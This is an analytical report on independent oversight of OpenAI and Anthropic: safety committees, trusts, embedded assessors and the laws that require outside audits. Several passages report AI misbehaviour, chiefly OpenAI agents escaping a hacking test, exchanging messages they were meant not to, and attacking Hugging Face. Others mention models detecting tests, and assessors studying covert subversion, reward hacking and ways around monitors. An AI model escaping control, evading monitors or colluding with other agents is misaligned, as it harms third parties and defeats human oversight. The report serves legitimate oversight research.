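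The protection has gaps. OpenAI must give California advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's permission. Abolishing the power to halt releases would plainly contradict the memorandum, but choosing members who are unlikely to use it would not. The memorandum also protects the committee's right to act but does not require it to act, so it helps little if the members approve a model they should have stopped.

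The best evidence that the committee acts comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, quotes the transcript of 12 May 2026, in which Kolter recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often delayed a model simply by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

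Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a press release, although he was describing his own committee's work. He spoke of requests rather than orders, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long OpenAI delayed them, why, or whether it would have delayed them anyway. Still, management appears to have accepted the committee's wishes at least twice, which is more than anyone can show for Google's advisory panels.

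### Who does the committee's work?

Not For Private Gain welcomed the testimony but doubted that the committee had the means to oversee a company of OpenAI's size. Staff at two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, wrote its report. They are not neutral, since they regard the restructuring as a "major loss for the public", but they checked each commitment and credited OpenAI where it had complied.

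The campaigners' first concern is that all the committee's members are part-time. The OpenAI Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the campaigners could find nobody whose job was to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to play down the nonprofit's oversight role. The description was still strange, because the nonprofit can halt the company's releases.

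The committee may have more help than is publicly known. In 2024 OpenAI promised to consult outside specialists on the committee's behalf, including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity official. Under the memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The board could therefore give the committee a large staff. OpenAI has not published the committee's budget or staffing, whereas DeepMind Health's panel published its spending to the pound.

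The committee has no staff of its own, so it has to rely on evidence from the teams whose work it reviews. Those teams changed in the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026) records in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders on cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle the different risks. That arrangement may suit the researchers, but a part-time committee would probably find it easier to question one team that covered all the risks.

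The second concern is the overlap between the two boards. When Not For Private Gain published its report, the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, his three colleagues from 2024. When the committee delays a model, members on both boards have to disregard the cost to a company they also direct. The memorandum requires annual training on this conflict. One advantage of sitting on both boards is that directors hear about the company's plans early.

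Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten, including D'Angelo, because Quora's chatbot service is a large OpenAI customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company, D'Angelo also held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. He could lose money through either tie if OpenAI slows down, though neither proves that he has ever judged a model leniently.

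These concerns are hard to settle because OpenAI has not published the contract that creates the approval right, the 2024 written consent, or its definition of a "safety and security" matter. The memorandum required OpenAI to send California the contract, so the state should know more than the public does. The campaigners want to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A broad definition of safety would include the Pentagon contract, but a narrow one might limit the committee to pre-release tests.

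The rules that the committee oversees are also out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangers the company tests for and what safeguards a dangerous model needs. As of September 2026, OpenAI had last revised the framework in April 2025, so it omitted the committee's power to halt a model that meets the thresholds. OpenAI had also intended to add safeguards for "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. It then judged that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might already have critical hacking capabilities, and promised to update the framework.

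In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The campaigners consider it weaker. It applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, for instance, while the older framework also covers models that only employees use. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer document, but the committee may be the main check on whether OpenAI keeps the broader promises in the older one.

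### What did the committee know about the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The table combines accounts from Not For Private Gain, news organisations and the state of California.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
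|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had begun to exchange messages |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4–7 July | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing |
| Between 7 and 16 July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
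| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report |
| 16 November | California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company |

OpenAI did not realise that its own models were behind the attack until a week had passed and Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour had not been running on these tests.

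Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody had, the memorandum partly explains why. The chair is entitled to any safety information the board receives, but that does not help him if staff or managers never inform the board. The committee can ask questions under its general authority to oversee safety, but its part-time members would have to know what to ask. If the committee did hear of the warnings, it either accepted the decision to continue or objected without success. Either would give the public more reason to doubt the committee than a failure to inform it would.

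The incident also showed that a review before release can come too late. The two delays Kolter described, like his committee's requests for data, concerned models approaching release. The agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before there was a release to approve. The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have set conditions for dangerous tests, but it would have had to follow the research continuously instead of waiting for a finished model.

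Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, a spokesperson said outside advisers were helping with a thorough review, "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The committee was a reasonable choice because it had the authority and its members had not run the tests. But it was also responsible for overseeing the practices that had failed, so it could not independently judge its own part in the failure. The campaigners were still asking about that part after the technical report came out.

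OpenAI did slow down afterwards. In August it said that many training and testing jobs for Astra would remain paused until they met stricter security requirements, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The committee may have demanded the pause, or managers may have decided on it themselves. A published record would be most useful for decisions like this one, because they delay the company's work.

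California's lawsuit suggests that the committee had much more to oversee. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. It says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The claims have yet to go to trial, and the count does not show how serious each incident was.

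The state sued both OpenAI and the Foundation, so the nonprofit that is supposed to restrain the company is now its co-defendant. The penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant are small for a company of this size, but the state also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. No committee decision has yet become public in enough detail to show that it changed how OpenAI tests its models.

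The case also shows how difficult it is to get information out of OpenAI, even with legal powers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigators. In the complaint, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings and may know far more than the investigators, but he has no duty to publish any of it.

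### A second director and a missing report

The agreements required a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the deadline as one year after the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in late October 2025. The two directors OpenAI added in July 2026 joined both boards, and both ran companies that were OpenAI customers.

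On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He is a prominent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. California's version of the commitment required the second director to be a "current" one, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. *OpenAI Report Card* nevertheless accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, but objects that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

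Christiano is the committee's second specialist who can question OpenAI's researchers on technical details. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he is not a complete outsider. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will take no part in the centre's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations, so the government loses some of his expertise as an evaluator.

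Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. California later included a sentence from his statement in its complaint, attributing it to "current and former employees". Because he published his doubts before he started, Christiano could resign in protest and expect people to believe him, which gives him some influence over managers.

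Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does badly by that standard. The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which might help. The first was due around the end of October 2026, and Not For Private Gain had found none by September. The campaigners asked OpenAI to state in the report when the committee had delayed models, how many staff the committee had, and how it had learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without answering these questions.

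### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the previous week, appealed to the committee in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They also addressed it to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and its Mission Advisory Council. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

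The researchers believed their contacts with outside safety organisations were part of their jobs. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for such contacts during the investigation. They denied leaking details to The Information about a model design that would be harder to monitor. One of them, Jasmine Wang, said she still had access to an executive's email because the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she had reported accidentally opening a sensitive message. This is one side of a dispute about confidential matters, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

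They also wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which matters for the committee whether or not the dismissals were fair. A part-time committee depends on employees who notice problems and are willing to report them, perhaps without going through their managers. The committee has no stated power to reinstate anybody, but it oversees OpenAI's safety practices, so it could ask whether employees still feel free to raise concerns and require clearer rules if they do not.

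In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outside organisations. OpenAI acted on the first request within weeks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named four organisations that would send assessors. One was METR, and the researchers had feared that OpenAI would stop working with it. OpenAI had promised such access in September, before the letter, so the letter was at most part of the reason OpenAI acted.

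### An advisory council at the same company

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which focuses on mental health, is only advisory. California's memorandum commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers but gives the council no role in judging whether OpenAI has done so. OpenAI could also close the council without notifying either state.

The committee can order safeguards, so it could in principle turn the council's advice into a requirement. That would depend on whether OpenAI counts harm to users' mental health as a "safety" matter under the secret contract, and on whether the council's advice reaches the committee. The memorandum has no provision for passing the advice on.

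### Anthropic's trust and the power to appoint

The outsiders on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors instead of reviewing releases. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance its mission against profit. Yoshino and Lemos called the trust "genuinely innovative" in July 2026 but complained that it operated almost entirely in secret. Its governing agreement was not public, the trustees served only one-year terms, and the shareholders' powers to override it were poorly understood.

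Anthropic revealed more in its October 2026 filing for an initial public offering, which Fortune described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). Trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, which removes one conflict of interest. The trust's power to elect directors has no end date, but an amendment can change it. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. The share loses this power once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

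The trust therefore protects the board from ordinary shareholders better than it protects the public from the founders. New investors cannot easily replace the trust's directors with people who care only about profit. But the trust's security depends on who must approve amendments, and the founders would dominate a general shareholder vote. One-year terms are a further weakness, because a trustee who needs reappointment every year is less free to make enemies than a member of Meta's Oversight Board, who serves for three years.

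Power over appointments works slowly and indirectly. Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic will release a model next week and believe it is dangerous. They can urge the directors to intervene, but the decision belongs to the directors. If the directors refuse, the trustees can choose new ones, who then have to learn about the model, form a majority and instruct the chief executive. By then, customers would probably be using the model. OpenAI's committee could simply withhold its approval if it knew of the danger in time.

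Appointing directors does give the trustees wider influence. Directors choose the chief executive, approve budgets and decide how quickly the company should grow, and these decisions determine how careful the company can be long before any model is ready. Managers cannot avoid the board's authority by arguing that a matter has nothing to do with safety. The trustees also need less technical knowledge than a committee that approves releases, because they judge people rather than models.

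OpenAI's nonprofit can also appoint and remove the company's directors, but its board would mostly be removing its own members. Anthropic's trustees are outsiders with no direct shareholding, but they cannot stop a particular model. Neither company has given outsiders the power both to remove directors and to stop a model.

A majority of Anthropic's board chosen by the trust could presumably vote to dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. It would then face employees who might side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's did, and founders who control most other shareholder votes. The trustees' best chance of restraining management may therefore be to choose directors whom the founders and employees already respect, before a dispute arises.

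## Do hired assessors and required audits do what panels could not?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trustees work part-time and learn about AI models mostly from the companies they oversee. In autumn 2026 both companies began bringing in embedded assessors, who can examine some of the evidence themselves. The assessors see more of a company's technical work than any panel has, but they can't stop a release, and the company decides how much they see and how long they stay. New laws will require some outside checks, although companies will usually still choose who carries them out.

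### How an assessor differs from a panel

Assessors examine AI models for a living, whereas panel members usually have other jobs. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. DeepMind Health's panel had £50,000 a year and hired security testers for two weeks to inspect the company's systems. An embedded assessor does much the same job as those testers on a larger scale, but agrees the brief with the company instead of with a panel.

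An assessor's remit is also narrower than a panel's. DeepMind Health's panel could ask how the company would make money, or why patients had heard so little about its work. An assessor usually checks safety claims, which OpenAI defines as specific assertions about a model that bear on its safety and can be tested with evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, built from such claims, that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) takes both definitions from principles that OpenAI published on 22 September. A good assessor can show that a claim is false, but the contract doesn't cover whether the company should build the model at all, and nobody expects an assessor to speak for users or for the people a model might harm.

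Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm while only the company's employees are using it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers learn little about those from the model alone. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped long before anyone would have sent a finished model to outside testers. Apollo stands to gain work if companies accept this argument, but the attack supports it.

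An assessor is easier to remove than a panel because its contract has an end date. Google had to announce that it was closing its external advisory council, and the press noticed, but a company that doesn't want an assessor back can quietly let the contract expire. An assessor with several clients and its own donors has less to lose from being dropped than a panel that exists for one company, so it may speak more freely, though it will still want to be invited back.

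### What OpenAI's testers could publish in 2025

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts at the time. Testers needed the company's written approval before they published anything. Confidential information included anything they created or discovered by using an unreleased model, as well as the terms of the contract. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

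The company said it reviewed drafts to protect confidential information and check the facts, and it approved several critical-sounding topics, including an Apollo report on one of its models. But a company with a right of approval rarely has to refuse permission, because testers can guess what it would reject and leave that out, and readers could not tell how often they did.

Two of the assessors who signed up in November 2026, Apollo and Transluce, got better terms. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential details, but the assessors decide what the rest of the report says and can tell readers if the cuts affected their conclusions. This is a real improvement in a year, and no law required it.

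### The four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces much of what the parties announced. The table shows what each assessor is to examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | At first, selected models and checkpoints (copies saved during training), training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers who can explain them |
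| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help OpenAI monitor and correct their training | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |

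Apollo Research's pilot is the most ambitious of the four. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. OpenAI wants to be able to claim that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not happened while employees used the models, and that monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the other three.

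*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter pilot by Transluce, lasting six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's report will list what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

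METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has agreed to open. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Earlier in 2026 a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get around that monitoring and found several weaknesses. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when they started.

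Goodfire fits the definition of an assessor least well. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings and will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some lessons as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make models safer, but it gives the public little independent information about the company.

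### Staff, disputes and redactions

Apollo's team can talk to OpenAI's employees but can't freely publish what they say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

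Such a rule is sensible in that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that embedding is best suited to uncover. Even without the rule, employees may be cautious. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed of breaking its rules on sensitive information, and their former colleagues may not want to test the limits of those rules.

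If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first takes the matter to its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Until now it has mostly lacked technical evidence from people who do not report to OpenAI's managers. The committee can halt a release if the evidence is bad enough, so it and the assessors could do more together than either could alone. Outsiders will not know whether the committee acted on the findings unless it starts to publish its decisions.

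The public will see less. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep those models secret, but they are often its most capable, and the Hugging Face attack came out of internal testing. The committee will learn of anything alarming that Transluce discovers about them, but the public will not.

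### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An ordinary employee can search internal documents and ask colleagues about anything odd, whereas assessors who receive only selected material have to know what to request. Meta's Oversight Board had the same problem when it asked about cross-check and had to rely on the company's answer.

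By that standard, OpenAI has not yet kept the promise. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reaches the same view of the whole programme, though he is glad it exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

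The dispute sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI now took the whole assessment to cover "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and objected to what he saw as an attempt to influence ongoing discussions. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, sided with Apollo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and too little to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check.

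Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. In November OpenAI divided Apollo's work into two stages and described the access only for the first, so the assessment could start with a small part of one model's training and widen later. But even the first-stage description covered much more than that, including several models and checkpoints, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. From one part of one model's training, Apollo would also learn almost nothing about whether models misbehave when employees use them, which is one of the four claims. If OpenAI does intend to widen the access, it can settle the argument by publishing a timetable.

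OpenAI has grounds for some limits, because thieves could reach its models through outsiders with deep access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Such risks could justify supervised computers and a ban on copying files. But the assessors already work on OpenAI's premises, and these risks do not explain why they should see only one part of one model's training.

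Apollo's right to describe its working conditions has already proved useful. Apollo complained at the start of a four-month assessment, when OpenAI could still change those conditions and still wanted credit for admitting outsiders. The nine members of Axon's ethics board explained what was wrong as they left, when they no longer had any leverage. Apollo has also never presented the arrangement as full oversight, and it put the word "towards" in the title of its announcement. If OpenAI doesn't change the conditions, Apollo will have to choose between publishing a report full of caveats and leaving.

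### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic made its promise first, in September 2026, and Altman made his pledge in response. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. The company was also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators who are expert in testing frontier models, hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially.

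Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its office, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), says the team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. According to the same report, Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

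On paper, these terms are closer to what Altman promised than OpenAI's own agreements are. An assessor who can look around and ask questions might find a problem that nobody at the company has recognised or wants to mention.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The daily routine is similar, but bank examiners have more power. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and the regulator that employs them can penalize it. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and it can sanction the company only by publishing.

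### METR's verdict on Anthropic's research

METR's work at Anthropic shows what deep access can produce. One of the main risks Anthropic assesses is that AI will speed up AI research. Each generation of models would then help build the next faster, leaving people less time to test the models and fix their flaws. Anthropic publishes reports on this risk and has set a threshold meant to give early warning.

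METR had already shown that it would disagree with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could have affected the answers. METR's research had also found that people are bad at judging this sort of thing. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

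In the autumn METR examined the matter again, using a private version of the August risk report and a large amount of other internal data, and published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.

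The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. It is based on the same access to internal data as the review.

Readers can't properly check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

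A reader therefore knows what METR concluded, roughly what kinds of evidence it used and how much of that evidence is missing. But the reader can't follow the argument from the evidence to the conclusions, or judge whether someone else would have reached different ones. This matters more because the evidence was ambiguous, so the conclusions could depend on who read it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together.

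Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If it has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them could spread the danger that METR was measuring. But the same details would be very valuable to Anthropic's competitors, so the company would want to keep them secret even if they posed no danger. Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart, although METR can at least say when it thinks a redaction goes too far.

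Readers who accept the conclusions are relying mainly on METR's reputation. METR disagreed with Anthropic in May and again in November, which is a good reason to trust it and a better one than any statement of independence. A second organisation that read the same evidence and reached its own conclusions would provide a real check without making anything public. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to admit several assessors, but for different areas of risk, so they would not quite provide that check.

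DeepMind Health's panel could publish whatever it knew, but it did not hear about plans at the parent company. METR learned far more about Anthropic but could publish much less of what it learned. A company will probably always insist on limiting either what reviewers learn or what they can publish. For a question as technical as this one, METR's position seems better, because an expert's conclusion from good evidence is more useful than a full account of weak evidence.

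Future assessments may be easier to check, because the categories of information that Anthropic said in October it could redact are narrower than the rule for this one, which let it redact anything non-public. How much easier will depend on what Anthropic counts as a detail of how its models are built. Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, so the filing was not an admission that METR had been right about July.

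### What governments require

All the arrangements described so far depend on the company's consent. Several governments have begun to require or encourage outside checks, but these rules vary widely in strength.

| Rule | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Hiring outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary, with no penalties |
| California's frontier AI law | Disclosing how the company uses outside assessors | The attorney general can seek fines |
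| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | The state |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The European Commission, through the EU's AI Act |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the earliest deadline but is the least binding. A company that has not hired an outside auditor by 31 December will have broken only a public promise. Anthropic says it also signed, and describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". The accord does not define independence, so a company could probably meet the pledge with a pilot of a few weeks. OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessments as meeting its commitments.

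California's law, in force since January 2026, is one of the laws that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a model. Violations, including misreporting what assessors did, can bring fines of up to $1 million each. However, a company that used no outside assessors could comply by saying so.

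Illinois went further in July 2026, when it became the first state to require the largest frontier developers to get an independent audit each year. The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. Nobody can tell how demanding the audits will be until auditors produce their first reports.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed of the four on outside evaluation. It covers models that could pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. A company that signs the code agrees to have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test these models. It must give the evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk, can keep information secure and have agreed to protect commercial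 secrets.

A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe with regard to the same risk. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable while so few organisations can do the work, but a company that offered poor terms might also find that nobody suitable applied.

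Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. Those that don't sign must show the European Commission in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories report on their evaluations to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, so the regulator may learn a good deal that the public does not.

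### What a legal duty changes

A legal duty removes the weakness that ended most of the panels, which was that companies were free to drop them. Google could decline to replace DeepMind Health's panel after a reorganisation because no law required it to have one. A developer covered by the Illinois law will still need an audit after it reorganises, and so will its large competitors. When Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, it argued that one company should not hold back alone. A duty that also covers competitors weakens that argument, at least where the law applies.

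Under most of these rules, the company still chooses the reviewer and usually pays. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and a company that dislikes one auditor can look for another. Assessors funded by donors face less of this pressure, and Transluce refused OpenAI's money, which shows that some can manage without fees. But there are few such organisations, and METR already works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If every large developer needs an audit in 2028, general consultancies will probably do much of the work, because they have the staff, but they also have other services to sell to the same clients.

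The lack of settled standards may prove a bigger obstacle. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against detailed rules written by others, but an AI auditor who checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework is using a standard that the company can rewrite. OpenAI's main framework was already out of date in September 2026. Experts also don't agree on how to measure the most important risks. METR criticized Anthropic's survey on basic matters such as sample size, and METR's own assessment in November was highly uncertain.

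Two proposals would make assessors' reports easier to compare. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a report on a model's abilities should disclose, including the exact system tested, the tools the model could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and borrows from auditing practice in other high-risk industries. Neither sets an acceptable level of risk, which auditors need a legislature or regulator to decide.

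Frontier companies release new models every few months, so an annual audit may also describe models that few people still use by the time it appears. Annual audits are better suited to things that change more slowly, such as whether a company reports incidents, protects employees who raise concerns and follows its own procedures. Embedded assessors can follow a model's training while there is still time to change the model. A law could require both, but none of these four requires a company to have assessors on its premises.

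Governments could also do the evaluations themselves, which would end the company's control over who reviews it. OpenAI says its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute led to concrete improvements in its systems. The company still resists public oversight of frontier models in the United States, arguing that the government lacks the expertise and capacity. This shortage is partly a matter of money, and a government could choose to hire more people.

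Political interference is harder to fix. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US centre had come under political pressure. Officials can replace a public evaluator's leaders, cut its budget or discourage it from criticising a company they favour, much as a company can with its own panel. METR and Transluce don't depend on a minister's approval, so they could still publish an unwelcome finding if staff at a public body felt unable to.

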